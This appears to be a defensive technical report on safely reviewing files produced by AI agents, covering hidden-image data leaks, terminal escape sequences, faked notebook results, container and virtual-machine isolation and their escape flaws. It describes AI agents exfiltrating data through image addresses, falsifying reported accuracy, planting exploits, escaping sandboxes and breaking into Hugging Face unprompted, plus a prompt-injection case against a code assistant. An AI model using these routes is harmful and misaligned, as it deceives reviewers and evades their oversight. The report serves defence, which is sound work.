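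Markdown can be unsafe to display because many programs allow HTML inside it and convert the whole document to HTML. They therefore need to sanitize the result after the conversion. In 2024, Jupyter fixed a flaw that could expose all the data a user had access to if they opened a malicious notebook with Markdown cells or previewed a malicious Markdown file. A reviewer can avoid such flaws by reading Markdown as plain text, which is usually easy.

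### Remote images

Even without a script, an HTML or Markdown document can reveal that someone has opened it. The document can include a picture by giving its web address, and the browser's request for the picture shows the server's operator that the document was opened. If the author gives each recipient a different picture address, the request also shows whose copy it was.

The picture's address can also carry private data. Suppose an AI agent can read confidential customer records but works in a container with no network access. It can still write a report containing a picture whose address includes a customer's name. When a reviewer opens the report on a laptop with an internet connection, the browser sends the name to the server hosting the picture as part of the request. Cutting off the agent's network access doesn't prevent this, because the leak happens on the reviewer's machine.

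Sanitizers often leave remote pictures in place because they are mainly designed to remove scripts. Sandboxing a frame doesn't block pictures. The content security policy shown above blocks them because it permits only pictures stored in the page. Disconnecting from the network before opening the report also works, as long as the reviewer closes the report before reconnecting. An ordinary link can carry data in the same way, but only if the reviewer clicks it.

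Before opening a report, the reviewer can search its source for `http` and look at the addresses. A long string of random-looking characters in an image's address is suspicious, though many legitimate websites use such addresses too. The search can miss addresses, because a page can contain them in other forms or assemble them with a script.

### Terminal control sequences

A terminal displays the output of command-line programs. Most of that output is ordinary text, but it can include *control sequences*, groups of characters that the terminal interprets as commands instead of displaying. They usually begin with the escape character (ASCII code 27). Programs use them to colour text, move the cursor, erase a line or change the window's title.

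A progress bar moves the cursor back and writes a new percentage over the old one. A malicious log can use the same method to write "all tests passed" over a line that reported a failure. The failure is still in the file, but the reviewer won't see it on the screen.

Control sequences can also run code in terminals with certain flaws. Debian's *CVE-2026-42851* describes such a flaw in versions of kitty, a popular terminal, before 0.47.0. Displaying a downloaded file with `cat`, the usual command for printing a file, could run the file author's Python code with the user's full privileges and without a prompt. Debian has fixed kitty in its trixie release but still lists the bookworm package as vulnerable.

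INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54057* (2026) describes another kitty flaw. Programs can request information from a terminal, such as which colours it is using, and the terminal replies through the same channel as keyboard input. kitty's reply could include attacker-chosen text containing line breaks. The *shell*, the program that reads typed commands, normally treats a line break as the Enter key, so it might run that text as a command. Version 0.47.3 fixes the flaw.

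iTerm2, a terminal for Mac computers, had a flaw that took two files to exploit. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-41253* (2026), displaying a text file in versions up to 3.6.9 could run code if the current folder also contained a malicious file with a suitable name. An attacker might find it hard to plant both files on a stranger's computer, but an AI agent that delivers a whole folder can easily include them. Mend.io's *CVE-2026-41253* (2026) lists 3.6.10beta1 as the first fixed version.

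Running an artifact in a container doesn't prevent these attacks if its output appears in the reviewer's usual terminal. The terminal interprets the output outside the container, so any code that a control sequence starts also runs outside the container.

*Escaping* the control characters makes a log safe to display. It means replacing each one with visible characters that the terminal doesn't obey. The command `cat -v` does this, writing the escape character as `^[`. A log that would normally show the word FAILED in red then looks like this:

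```
^[[31mFAILED^[[0m
```

`cat -v` sends the terminal only printable characters, tabs and line breaks, so the terminal receives no commands to execute. It also escapes accented letters and non-Latin scripts, which makes them hard to read. Since version 3.5.4, iTerm2 has had a "Literal Mode" that shows control characters without executing them, according to release notes posted by 1PW (2024) in *iTerm2 for Mac*.

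Some tools escape control characters automatically. When Git downloads a repository, it displays messages from the server, and Schindelin (2025) warned that control sequences in them could hide information from users. Since version 2.55, Git has masked most of these sequences by default. It still allows colours, because Schindelin and Pohořelský thought it highly unlikely that attackers could use them to mislead anyone, although text in the same colour as the background would be invisible. Setting `sideband.allowControlCharacters` to `false` makes Git mask colours as well. The setting covers only messages from the server, so a reviewer still needs `cat -v` or a similar tool for the repository's files.

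### Displays that mislead without running code

A file can deceive its reader even if every program that handles it has no security flaws. For example, an HTML report can include white text on a white background. An AI reviewer that reads the source will receive this text, but a person looking at the page won't see it, so the two may reach different conclusions about the report.

Some Unicode characters can make malicious code look harmless. They include characters that change the direction of text, which languages such as Arabic and Hebrew need, but which can also make code appear on the screen in a different order from the one the computer reads. GitHub displays a warning on files that contain these direction-changing characters, but the files aren't necessarily malicious. For instance, the warning appears on *iterm2 tmux* (wm, 2012), a copy of some release notes.

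A notebook's saved outputs can also be false. They are ordinary entries in the file, so an author can edit an accuracy of 61% to read 94% without changing the code. Jupyter's sanitizer wouldn't remove the false number, because a number can't execute code. A Jupyter signature shows only that the user's installation accepted the outputs, not that they are correct.

Opening a file in an isolated environment limits what its code can do but doesn't make the display more accurate. To detect deception, a reviewer has to compare the display with the file's source or reproduce the result. For a notebook, that means clearing the outputs and then testing the code like any other untrusted program.

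## What containers, virtual machines and separate computers keep apart

Many of the precautions described so far involve opening an artifact in an isolated environment. An *isolation boundary* is whatever separates that environment from the things the reviewer wants to protect. It can be simple, like a second user account on the same laptop, or inconvenient, like a computer with no network connection. Boundaries differ mainly in what the artifact's code still shares with the reviewer's system, which matters because a flaw in a shared part may let the code cross the boundary.

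### The kernel

The *kernel* is the central program of an operating system. It manages the memory, disks and network connections and controls which programs may use them. An ordinary program can't read a disk directly, so to open `results.csv`, it sends the kernel a request called a *system call*. The kernel checks whether the program's user may read that file, then fetches the data.

Linux has about 350 system calls, and a mistake in the code behind any of them could let a program get past the kernel's checks. The kernel also enforces most other restrictions on the machine, so a program that takes control of it can generally read every file and every other program's memory. gVisor's *Security Model*, written by the isolation tool's developers, describes flaws reached through system calls as the kind attackers exploit most often. It attributes this partly to C, the language most kernels are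 written in, because C is prone to security mistakes.

### User accounts and containers

A reviewer can create a second account on their computer and open artifacts only there. The kernel then stops the artifact's code from reading the private files of the reviewer's main account. The code can still use the network, start most installed programs and read anything that all users may read. An attacker could reach the main account only through a flaw in the kernel or in a program with administrator rights, or through a private folder that the reviewer has left open to other users. A second account doesn't slow the computer down, but the reviewer has to switch accounts and move files between them.

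A *container* gives a group of programs its own view of the computer, with separate files, running programs and network connections. However, these programs send their system calls to the same kernel as the reviewer's browser and password manager. Docker, the best-known tool for making containers, blocks only 44 of the roughly 350 system calls by default. According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, code confined this way is "only one system call away from host compromise", where the *host* is the real computer running the container.

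An attacker can also look for a flaw in the *container runtime*, the program that sets up the container. A *user namespace* makes both kinds of attack harder. This setting gives code that appears to be the administrator inside the container only an ordinary user's powers outside it. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, reports that the developers of LXC, another container system, consider containers without this setting fundamentally insecure, so they don't treat escapes from them as security bugs.

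### gVisor's second kernel

gVisor, which Google developed, puts another kernel between the container and the real one. This extra kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program written in Go, a language that prevents most memory mistakes. Suppose a program in the container asks for its own process number, which identifies it among the running programs. gVisor intercepts the request and answers it from its own list, so the host's kernel never receives the call. For requests that need the host, such as reading a shared file, the Sentry and a helper program make their own, more limited calls.

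According to gVisor, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's Linux kernel, which share no code. *Security Model* adds that gVisor offers little defence against side-channel attacks, in which a program infers secrets from the behaviour of the shared processor.

Intercepting calls takes time. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes AI agents running under gVisor in healthcare, reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds to open a network connection and 20–40% overhead on sequential file reads. A model that normally takes a minute to read from disk might take about 72 to 84 seconds. Compatibility problems are less predictable than these delays. A program won't work if it needs a feature the Sentry lacks.

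### Virtual machines and Firecracker

A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer, or *guest*, with its own kernel. The processor of the real computer, or *host*, helps keep the guest's memory separate from the host's. An attacker who takes over a guest's kernel is still inside the virtual machine, whereas taking over the kernel from inside a container gives the attacker control of the host. This is the main reason security engineers consider virtual machines a stronger boundary than containers.

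The guest still depends on software that runs on the host. On Linux, this usually includes KVM, a part of the host's kernel, and a *virtual machine monitor*, a program that simulates disks and network cards. An attacker has to find a flaw in one of these or in other host code that handles the guest's data.

Amazon built Firecracker to make the software that runs virtual machines smaller and faster. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) explains that the company had ruled out containers for Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs, because they did not isolate customers from one another strongly enough, while ordinary virtual machines were too slow for the features customers wanted. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, a common alternative. One server can start as many as 150 Firecracker virtual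 machines, called *microVMs*, per second.

*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that runs each AI agent's job in its own microVM, and reports that starting one takes a few hundred milliseconds at most. That delay hardly matters to someone reviewing one folder, but it adds up when an automated reviewer runs thousands of tiny checks. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs are both too cumbersome for a 50-millisecond Python call, and instead confines the code with the host kernel's own restrictions. The code then shares that kernel, as it would in a container.

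Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020), in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, ran the same processor, network, memory and file tests on all three systems and directly on Linux:

| Where the test ran | System calls allowed to the host's kernel | Lines of host kernel code used | Network round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly on Linux | All | 63,163 | 146 microseconds |
| Linux container | All but 44 | 90,595 | 149 microseconds |
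| gVisor | 53 | 91,161 | 319 microseconds |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 | 371 microseconds |

The systems have changed since 2020, so the exact figures are out of date. Calculations on the processor ran at about the same speed on all the systems tested, which suggests that testing a small classifier in a microVM need not take much longer. In large network transfers, gVisor reached only 0.8 gigabits per second on a 10-gigabit connection.

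The second column supports the designers' claims about security. The third shows, more surprisingly, that all three systems caused the host's kernel to run more of its code than the tests did on their own, and that gVisor used slightly more than an ordinary container. However, Anjali and colleagues measured the code that a few ordinary tests used, not the code an attacker could reach, and they say their method gives only a hint about security. An attacker in a container can try more than 300 system calls directly, with arguments of their choice, while one in a microVM has to go through the monitor or KVM.

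Experts disagree about how gVisor compares with a virtual machine. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation as weaker because it relies on the host's operating system. gVisor's developers respond that a virtual machine's safety depends on what the host exposes to it, and that code that simulates devices can be more complex than a system call. They have an interest in defending gVisor, but the flaws found in 2026 support their warning against trusting virtualization just because it uses special hardware.

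### Qubes OS

Firecracker doesn't provide a display, so a reviewer can't open a browser window in a microVM to look at a notebook's charts. They would have to send the page to a browser elsewhere, which would then interpret the untrusted file.

Qubes OS is a desktop operating system that runs programs in separate virtual machines but shows their windows together on one screen, with coloured borders that identify where each window comes from. A reviewer can open an HTML report in a *disposable*, a virtual machine that Qubes creates for one task and deletes afterwards. If the report contains malicious code, the code runs in a machine that holds none of the reviewer's other files.

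The disposable virtual machine uses the same hardware as everything else on the computer, and the same copy of Xen, the program that runs the virtual machines. To break out of it, an attacker would need a flaw in Xen, the processor or the Qubes services that copy files and display windows.

Qubes needs plenty of memory, runs well on only some computers and takes several seconds to start a disposable virtual machine. By default, its virtual machines can't use the graphics card, so they can't run large models at a reasonable speed. It suits a reviewer who reads many documents better than one who has to test a neural network.

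### Remote screens and offline computers

The reviewer can instead open the artifact on another computer and view that computer's screen over a network. If the connection carries only pixels to the reviewer and only keystrokes and mouse movements back, the reviewer's computer never parses the artifact. An attacker would have to exploit a flaw in the viewing program, for example in the code that decompresses the picture, or attack other machines that the remote computer can reach. The picture lags somewhat, and the reviewer can't easily copy text from it.

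Remote-desktop programs often share the clipboard, printers and local folders as well as the screen, unless the user turns off this sharing. A text connection such as SSH gives less protection because it sends the remote program's output, including any control sequences, to the reviewer's own terminal.

An *air-gapped* computer has no network connection, so it shares only what people carry to and from it. Malicious code on it can't send anything out over a network. To reach another computer, the code has to travel on a USB drive or in a file that somebody later opens there. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, spread to isolated machines on USB drives. Researchers have shown that air-gapped computers can leak data through sound, light or radio signals, but the attacker needs a receiver nearby.

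Air-gapping has little effect on computing speed but is very inconvenient. The reviewer needs a second computer and has to bring over every package the artifact depends on, and a large model can take a long time to copy. They also need a safe way to take the results back, because a drive full of output files can carry malicious code. If the results are only a few numbers, the reviewer can avoid this risk by typing them in by hand.

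### Flaws in the boundaries themselves

On November 5, 2025, developers released fixes for three flaws in runc, the container runtime that Docker uses by default. Each could let code in a container take over the host. Several serious flaws in virtual machines followed in 2026:

| Flaw | What it affected | Severity out of 10 | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881 | Containers started by runc | 7.3 each | runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 or 1.4.0-rc.3 |
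| CVE-2026-99999 ("PwnEscape") | Virtual machines on Linux hosts | 9.3 | An updated Linux kernel on the host |
| CVE-2026-99312 | Virtual machines on AMD hosts that allow nested virtualization | 8.8 or 5.6 | An updated host kernel, or turning nested virtualization off |

Sarai, who maintains runc, notes that runc's severity scores for these flaws would probably be higher for a networked system such as Docker. The attacks worked only against containers with custom settings for attaching files and folders. But CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) points out that those settings can come from a Dockerfile, the list of steps for building a container. An AI agent's folder may well include one. A reviewer who built the agent's container with a vulnerable runc could have been attacked through the tool they were using for protection. Putting the same files in a standard container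 of their own would have avoided these flaws.

PwnEscape came out of a $1 million challenge in which the cloud company Vercel invited researchers to break its sandbox, which uses Firecracker. Vercel said it would pay only for attacks that broke the boundary, not for flaws found only by reading code. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), a researcher showed that a guest could read small pieces of memory from Vercel's production hosts. The researcher also crashed a host and took control of one, but only on test machines. Vercel said nobody in the challenge had read a customer's files or secrets.

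The flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, which handles data that guests send, and not in Firecracker. A virtual machine has its own kernel but still relies on the host's, so a reviewer who runs one needs to keep both kernels up to date.

CVE-2026-99312, a flaw in KVM, affected only hosts that let a virtual machine run another virtual machine inside itself, which few reviewers need. Researchers from Terra Security used it to read about 127 gigabytes of memory on a server belonging to the cloud company DigitalOcean. Such memory can include other customers' data. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that the Linux kernel's security team scored the flaw 8.8, while Red Hat gave it a preliminary score of 5.6 because Red Hat assumed that an attacker could only crash the host. The higher score fits the evidence better because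 the researchers had read memory on a live server, in an attack that DigitalOcean confirmed, and had changed the kernel's memory on a machine of their own.

Updates don't reach everyone at once. DigitalOcean patched its own servers, but KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* (2026) found that Debian's stable releases still lacked the fix on November 21, four days after fixed kernels became available. The reviewer can turn off nested virtualization until the fix arrives.

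Flaws can also go unnoticed for years. *Арендовал виртуалку* (Antipov, 2026) describes ITScape, a KVM flaw that nobody spotted for two years and that could let a guest gain administrator rights on the host. Another KVM flaw, Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), had been in the code for 16 years and let a guest crash the physical server (Antipov, 2026, *16 лет в коде*). Hyunwoo Kim discovered Januscape, which affected both Intel and AMD processors (Krčmář, *Januscape*).

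Researchers disclosed at least four ways to break through the Linux virtual-machine boundary between June and November 2026. The Hacker News reported no known real-world attacks using PwnEscape or CVE-2026-99312. However, no method exists for detecting past attempts to exploit CVE-2026-99312, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence that nobody has exploited it.

### Openings made on purpose

An attacker doesn't need any of these flaws if the reviewer has already given the artifact's code access to something valuable. gVisor's developers write that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture". For example, `runsc do`, a command for trying gVisor out quickly, lets the sandboxed program read every file on the host by default. The gVisor documentation explains this and recommends another method for security tests, but someone who copied the command from a tutorial might not know.

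Shared folders are the most common gap in isolation. A reviewer who shares their home folder with a container to make one artifact available also shares any credentials saved there. If the container can write to the folder, its code can change files that the reviewer's own programs later run. It is safer to share only the artifact's folder, as read-only, and to provide an empty folder for results. The results are untrusted too, so opening that folder in a code editor on the host could run code outside the container.

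Some development tools also request access to the host's devices or to the channel that controls Docker. Anyone who can give Docker commands can usually take over the host, because Docker normally runs with administrator rights. Sarai mentions a tool at the software company SUSE that exposed all the host's device files inside a container, which Sarai considered unsafe and inadvisable.

If a virtual machine and its host share a clipboard in both directions, code in the virtual machine may be able to read a password that the reviewer copies on the host, or replace the copied text with a command that the reviewer then pastes into a terminal. Qubes reduces this risk by giving each virtual machine its own clipboard and requiring extra key presses to move text between them.

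Large models are harder to test without a graphics card. Giving a container access to the card exposes its *driver*, which is large, complicated software that runs partly in the host's kernel. Such drivers rely on `ioctl`, a very broad system call that gVisor's developers say can be difficult or even impossible to filter safely. A virtual machine can take over a whole card instead, but the host can't use it at the same time, and malicious code might alter the card's own software. Testing a small model on the processor avoids these problems.

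Network access can let data out even when the isolation boundary holds. Vercel's firewall runs outside the microVM, where the code inside can't change it. But Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the security startup AIR found a flaw in the network filter that let an agent send data to servers not on the approved list. Compare the Cloud's *Vercel Stakes $1 Million on Nobody Breaking Its AI Sandbox* (2026) makes the same point about earlier incidents, in which AI agents got out through an overlooked network path without having to attack the virtual machine.

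Secrets can also leak through approved services, as when ARTEX's credential stealer uploaded them to Hugging Face. Storing credentials inside the boundary makes this worse, as it did on Hugging Face's own workers. Tracekit Box tries to avoid this by keeping an agent's credentials outside the microVM and making approved requests on the agent's behalf.

The network access, shared folders and credentials given to an isolated environment can matter more than the type of boundary around it. An ordinary container with no network and one read-only folder may protect a reviewer better than a microVM that holds the reviewer's cloud password. Malicious code in the container would need a flaw in the kernel or the runtime to do any damage outside, while code in the microVM would only have to read the password and send it out.

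### Is a container enough?

Many developers consider a container adequate for opening untrusted files, and past attacks mostly support that view. The worms, credential stealers and malicious models described in earlier sections generally took whatever the infected program could already read, so an empty container with no network access would have exposed little of value. The runc flaws do little to change this for reviewers who use their own container settings. Containers are also quick to set up and work well with graphics cards, so reviewers are more likely to keep using them.

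But that record comes from a period when most victims used no isolation. As with restricted loaders, wider adoption of containers would give attackers more reason to use a valuable kernel exploit to escape.

People who want stronger separation argue that AI systems are getting better at finding software flaws. PwnEscape is good evidence for this. The researcher behind it told The Hacker News that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the "primary reasoning engine" in the work, although people directed it and checked the results. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. An AI system might therefore be able to find a flaw in the reviewer's kernel and put an exploit for it in the artifact it hands over.

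Another argument for virtual machines is that large companies use them to run other people's code. Amazon runs Lambda in Firecracker virtual machines, and several companies that sell sandboxes for AI agents also use Firecracker. gVisor's developers state that "containers are not a sandbox". But cloud companies face a larger risk than a single reviewer does, because they run code from many strangers on hardware that holds other customers' data.

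PwnEscape is also a reason not to rely on virtual machines alone, since it broke out of one. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper about a microVM sandbox for Macs, accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but stresses that security depends on implementation as well as design. AI that can find flaws in a kernel can look for them in KVM too. A virtual machine still exposes less to attack than a container does, and the reviewer can combine the two, as Vercel does by running each customer's code in a container inside a microVM.

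A well-configured container is reasonable for files from the internet whose likely author is a thief looking for easy passwords. The case for a virtual machine is much stronger when the files come from an advanced AI system that might be trying to harm its reviewer. A virtual machine adds perhaps a second to a review that may take hours, and an attacker then needs a rarer kind of flaw to escape. Some reviewers already have part of this protection without knowing it, because Docker Desktop runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine on Macs and Windows computers. However, that virtual machine can usually reach the user's shared folders, so an attacker who escapes the container may not need to escape the virtual machine too.

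## Setting up a review that protects the reviewer

An isolation boundary is only one part of a safe review. The reviewer also has to decide what to put inside it, what to let out and how much they can learn without running anything. These decisions fit into a routine of seven steps:

1. Receive the artifact without opening it.
2. Record its hash.
3. Sort the files by type.
4. Convert each file to a plainer form in a disposable environment.
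5. Read only the plain forms.
6. If reading leaves a question open, run the original in a fresh disposable environment.
7. Destroy the environments.

Some reviews can end without running anything, for example if the source code shows that the agent tested a classifier on its own training data.

### Receiving, hashing and sorting

The agent should hand over a single archive file, which the reviewer copies to a place where the agent can't change it. The reviewer shouldn't unpack it yet, because many file managers may open files to draw thumbnails when someone views a folder. The Invisible Things (2013), a blog from the developers of Qubes OS, advises turning thumbnails off.

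A program such as `sha256sum` computes the archive's hash, a 64-character fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the archive does. The reviewer keeps the hash on a machine that never runs the artifact, and checks the archive against it before running the model or passing it to a colleague. A match shows that the archive hasn't changed, but not that it is safe.

The reviewer should unpack and sort the files inside a disposable environment, because the program that unpacks the archive is also a parser. They can keep a short list of accepted types, such as safetensors files, JSON, Python source, notebooks and PNG images, and send anything else back to the agent to save as one of those types.

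Later tools must not guess a file's type. The Invisible Things gives the example of ImageMagick, a program for converting images. If a file is supposed to contain raw pixels but looks more like a PDF, ImageMagick may parse it as a PDF. The developers prevented this by naming the format in the command.

### Plainer forms for each type of file

A plainer form keeps what the reviewer needs to read and drops the parts that a program might act on. Every conversion loses something:

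| File | Plainer form | What the reviewer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Tensor names, shapes and raw numbers | The architecture, the metadata and any way to run the model |
| Source code, settings or README | Text with control characters and unusual characters shown as codes | Formatting, navigation between files and easy reading of non-English text |
| Notebook | The text of its cells, without outputs | Charts, tables and saved results |
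| Dataset | A table of plain values | Metadata and links to other files |
| PDF or office document | A picture of each page | Formulas, macros, links and form fields |

Nobody can judge a model by reading millions of weights, but simple calculations can show whether the model is as large as the agent claims, whether any weights are infinite, and which layers differ from the model the agent started with. If the weights arrive as a pickle, the converter has to use a restricted loader, or the reviewer can ask for safetensors instead.

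Escaping source code makes hidden characters visible, so a character that reverses the direction of text appears as `\u202e`.

A notebook is a JSON file, so a short script can copy the text of each cell without Jupyter. The reviewer then sees how the agent calculated its accuracy but not the accuracy it reported, which is a small loss because a saved number can be false anyway.

The converter needs isolation because it opens the original file. LibreOffice, a free office suite, can convert most office documents, but Ubuntu's *USN-8352-1* (2026) describes a flaw that could let a crafted document run programs under the user's account. Ubuntu's *USN-8534-1* lists more such flaws, including one in how LibreOffice imports tracked changes in spreadsheets. Converting a malicious document on a laptop therefore carries much the same risk as opening it there.

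Isolating the converter doesn't make its output safe. A malicious PDF that takes over the converter can make it return another malicious PDF instead of a clean one. The Invisible Things proposes accepting only a "Simple Representation", a format so simple that the receiving program can read it safely whatever it contains.

A page can be sent as a width, a height and three numbers for the colour of each pixel. If a page is 1,240 pixels wide and 1,754 high, with one byte per number, its pixels take exactly 1,240 × 1,754 × 3 = 6,524,880 bytes. The receiving program rejects any other length. If the converter sends other data of the right length, the reviewer sees a page of coloured noise.

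A compromised converter can also return a harmless-looking page that doesn't match the original. Converting each file in its own environment prevents a malicious PDF from changing how the source code appears. After the review, the reviewer can keep using the version they checked, for instance by loading the converted weights instead of the originals.

### Dangerzone

Dangerzone applies this method to PDFs, office documents, images and e-books. The Freedom of the Press Foundation maintains it for journalists, who often have to open files from strangers. The foundation's *Dangerzone for Journalists* compares the result to a photocopy.

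Dangerzone never opens the document itself. According to the FOSDEM talk *Dangerzone containers that contain containers that contain attackers* (2025), it passes the document to a container and gets back only pixels. The Eclectic Light Company's *How to open a suspicious document or app* (2026) explains that Dangerzone then assembles the pixels into a new PDF and uses text recognition to make it searchable. This restores the searchability that the original Qubes converter lost.

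*Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, 2024) describes how Dangerzone isolates the program that opens a document. Dangerzone is designed on the assumption that a determined attacker will take over this program, so the program runs under gVisor, inside a second container, with no network connection, no shared folders and a file system it can't change.

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone 0.8.1 is out* (2024) supports the assumption. It reports that an office document with embedded audio could run code inside the container. The developers called such flaws "expected" and said they did not compromise Dangerzone by themselves, although an attacker could combine one with a way to escape the container.

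In April 2026, researchers disclosed a Linux kernel flaw, copy.fail, that let any user of a machine gain administrator rights. *April is the cruelest month* (2026), by Dangerzone's developers at Freedom of the Press Foundation, reports that the published exploit failed inside Dangerzone because gVisor doesn't support the feature it attacks.

Dangerzone makes a safe copy but can't show whether the original was malicious, so someone who wants to know whether an AI agent tried to attack them has to examine the original in some other way. The copy is a picture, so it also hides how a document works. If a spreadsheet shows an accuracy of 94%, for example, the reviewer can't see the formula and so can't tell whether the agent left out the worst results. The copy does help by removing white text on a white background, so a person and an AI model reading it see nearly the same page.

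Reviewers who want to use Dangerzone on an offline Linux computer need the `dangerzone-full` package, because the ordinary Linux package now downloads its conversion environment when the user first needs it (Freedom of the Press Foundation, *Dangerzone 0.11.0 released*, 2026).

A safe copy doesn't protect a reviewer who opens the original by mistake. The Qubes converter adds `.trusted.pdf` to the copy's name and hides the original. For long manuals, where search and links matter, The Invisible Things suggests opening the original in a disposable virtual machine instead.

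### Credentials and network access

The most important design choice is which credentials and network connections to give the environment. Malicious code in a disposable environment can do little damage outside it unless the code escapes, finds something valuable to send out, or can reach other machines. Removing only the credentials or only the network is not enough, because code without credentials can still attack other computers on the reviewer's network, and code without a connection can still hide credentials in its results.

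*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, published in May 2026, shows what happens when a container keeps both. It describes two *penetration tests* (authorised attempts to break into a system) that Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM ran on proprietary AI agent products in 2025.

The first product was an assistant that examined bug reports and source code on GitHub and suggested fixes. It ran in a container and was supposed to use only a short list of approved commands. The researchers found that someone without permission to change the code could file a bug report that led the assistant to run commands not on the list. They then connected from the container to their own server.

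The container also still had access to cloud storage, which held copies of the repositories that users had registered with the assistant, so an attacker could start from one project and reach other people's code. The company's monitoring didn't flag the activity, because it came from a trusted internal service.

The second product let users build their own agents. Its container allowed unrestricted outgoing connections and held leftover certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files also persisted from one container to the next, so one user might have been able to read another's data.

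Eykholt and colleagues recommend running such work under an account with few permissions, blocking outgoing connections except to approved addresses, and removing secrets and unnecessary tools from the container. Access should depend on the task, so that a job on one repository can't read another. For the GitHub assistant, the simplest remedy would be to copy only the relevant repository into the container and give the container no access to cloud storage.

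Two tests can't show how common these mistakes are, but similar ones occur elsewhere. UT Austin RSOC's *A free GitHub account was all it took* reports that in 2026 the firm Novee Security scanned about 30,000 prominent GitHub repositories and found more than 300, or about 1%, in which an outsider could manipulate the automated systems that test and publish code. These systems often hold powerful credentials because they release the finished software.

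Credentials usually end up in a review environment for a practical reason, such as downloading the artifact or posting the verdict. The reviewer can divide the work among three machines:

- The first has permission to download the artifact, but never opens it.
- The second opens and runs the artifact, but has no credentials.
- The third has permission to post the verdict, but receives only a few checked values from the second.

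CodeRabbit's server did not separate these jobs, so a checking tool ran on a machine that also held the company's GitHub key.

Some organisations provide a *package proxy*, a server that fetches approved packages on request, so reviewers don't have to download them beforehand. The proxy then becomes part of the boundary. Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) explains that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped OpenAI's test environment through a previously unknown flaw in such a proxy.

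Withholding a credential from untrusted code is safer than only hiding the credential's value. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, describes a setting that gives sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a real password. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the password when a command contacts an approved address. Malicious code can't read the password, but it can still use it to make requests to those addresses. Soldani also describes a stricter setting that withholds the credential.

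### What comes out of the environment

Anything that leaves the environment is as untrusted as the artifact. NVD's *CVE-2023-39342* (2023) describes a flaw in Dangerzone's command-line version, which printed messages from its container directly in the user's terminal. A malicious document that had taken over the container could therefore display false messages there, and so could file names. Version 0.4.2 fixed the flaw, and Dangerzone now replaces control characters with a harmless symbol.

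The reviewer can reduce this risk by accepting only a few fields with fixed types and limits. For a software test, these might be:

| Field | Values the reviewer accepts |
|---|---|
| `build` | `ok`, `failed` or `timed_out` |
| `tests_passed` | A whole number from 0 to 10,000 |
| `seconds` | A whole number from 0 to 3,600 |

A small program outside the environment checks the size of the result, then each field, and rejects the whole result if anything is missing, extra or out of range. A result that passes cannot contain a script, a web address or a control sequence.

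Narrow fields also limit how much data can leak. A field with n possible values can carry at most log₂ n bits, so a choice among four results can carry at most two. A comment of 200 ordinary keyboard characters can carry about 1,300 bits, enough for several passwords. Putting the comment in a JSON field doesn't lower this limit if the field accepts any text.

The format doesn't guarantee that a result is true. Malicious code can report `ok` for a failed build because `ok` is an allowed value. The reviewer should therefore export raw outputs, such as a classifier's predictions, and score them elsewhere.

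After the run, the reviewer stops the environment's programs and deletes its disk, any attached storage and any saved state. Otherwise, the next artifact may have access to data from the last one, as could have happened in the second product that Eykholt and colleagues tested. The reviewer keeps the packed archive, its hash and the checked results.

### Human and AI reviewers

A person and an AI model that read only escaped text are equally safe from the file-based attacks described in this report, because reading the text doesn't load a model file, render a page or install a package. The person may still open the original file, which an AI model without tools can't do. An AI model with a shell can trigger every one of those attacks, because it can load, build and run files.

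The text of an artifact can also mislead an AI reviewer, even one without tools.

Anthropic's Code Review service, for example, reads code without running it. Several agents examine a proposed change on GitHub and the code around it, then post comments. Soldani, who checked the handbook against Anthropic's documentation in November 2026, writes that the service works "without building or running" the code, has read-only access to the repository during a review and doesn't push changes. Anthropic's *Code Review* says a review takes 20 minutes and costs $15–25 on average.

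The service can take review instructions from a file called `REVIEW.md`, but it uses the copy on the project's main branch or the branch the change would join, so a proposed change can't rewrite the instructions for its own review. This doesn't help with a new folder from an AI agent, because the agent wrote everything in it. The reviewer has to supply the instructions from elsewhere.

The permissions can also be wider than the review needs because, according to Anthropic, installing the service's GitHub app grants a broader set that other Claude features share. The local `/code-review` command runs in a Claude Code session on the user's own computer, so the hosted service's limits may not apply there.

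AI reviewers often have a shell even when their job is only to read. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested agents with tools for reading files, searching and running commands. Their instructions were to read the code and not to assume it was safe because of its stated purpose. A shell makes it easier to explore a large project, but a reviewer can search without one. Soldani describes a restricted mode, `claude --restricted`, that removes Claude Code's command-running tools by default, keeps its file tools inside the chosen folders and ignores the project's settings.

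Runabilly, by contrast, exists to build and run code. Ohta, Harris and Carbon (2026), in *AI-assisted pre-review of open-source software submissions*, describe using it for the Bioinformatics Open Source Conference, whose volunteer reviewers check whether submitted software works. Runabilly creates a disposable Docker container and copies a project into it. An AI agent then works out how to install, build and test the project. It had one hour for each project and reported one of four results:

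| Result | Projects | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 17 | The project built and passed its tests |
| Warning | 18 | The project built, but the container lacked something the full tests needed |
| Failure | 5 | Runabilly could not produce a working build |
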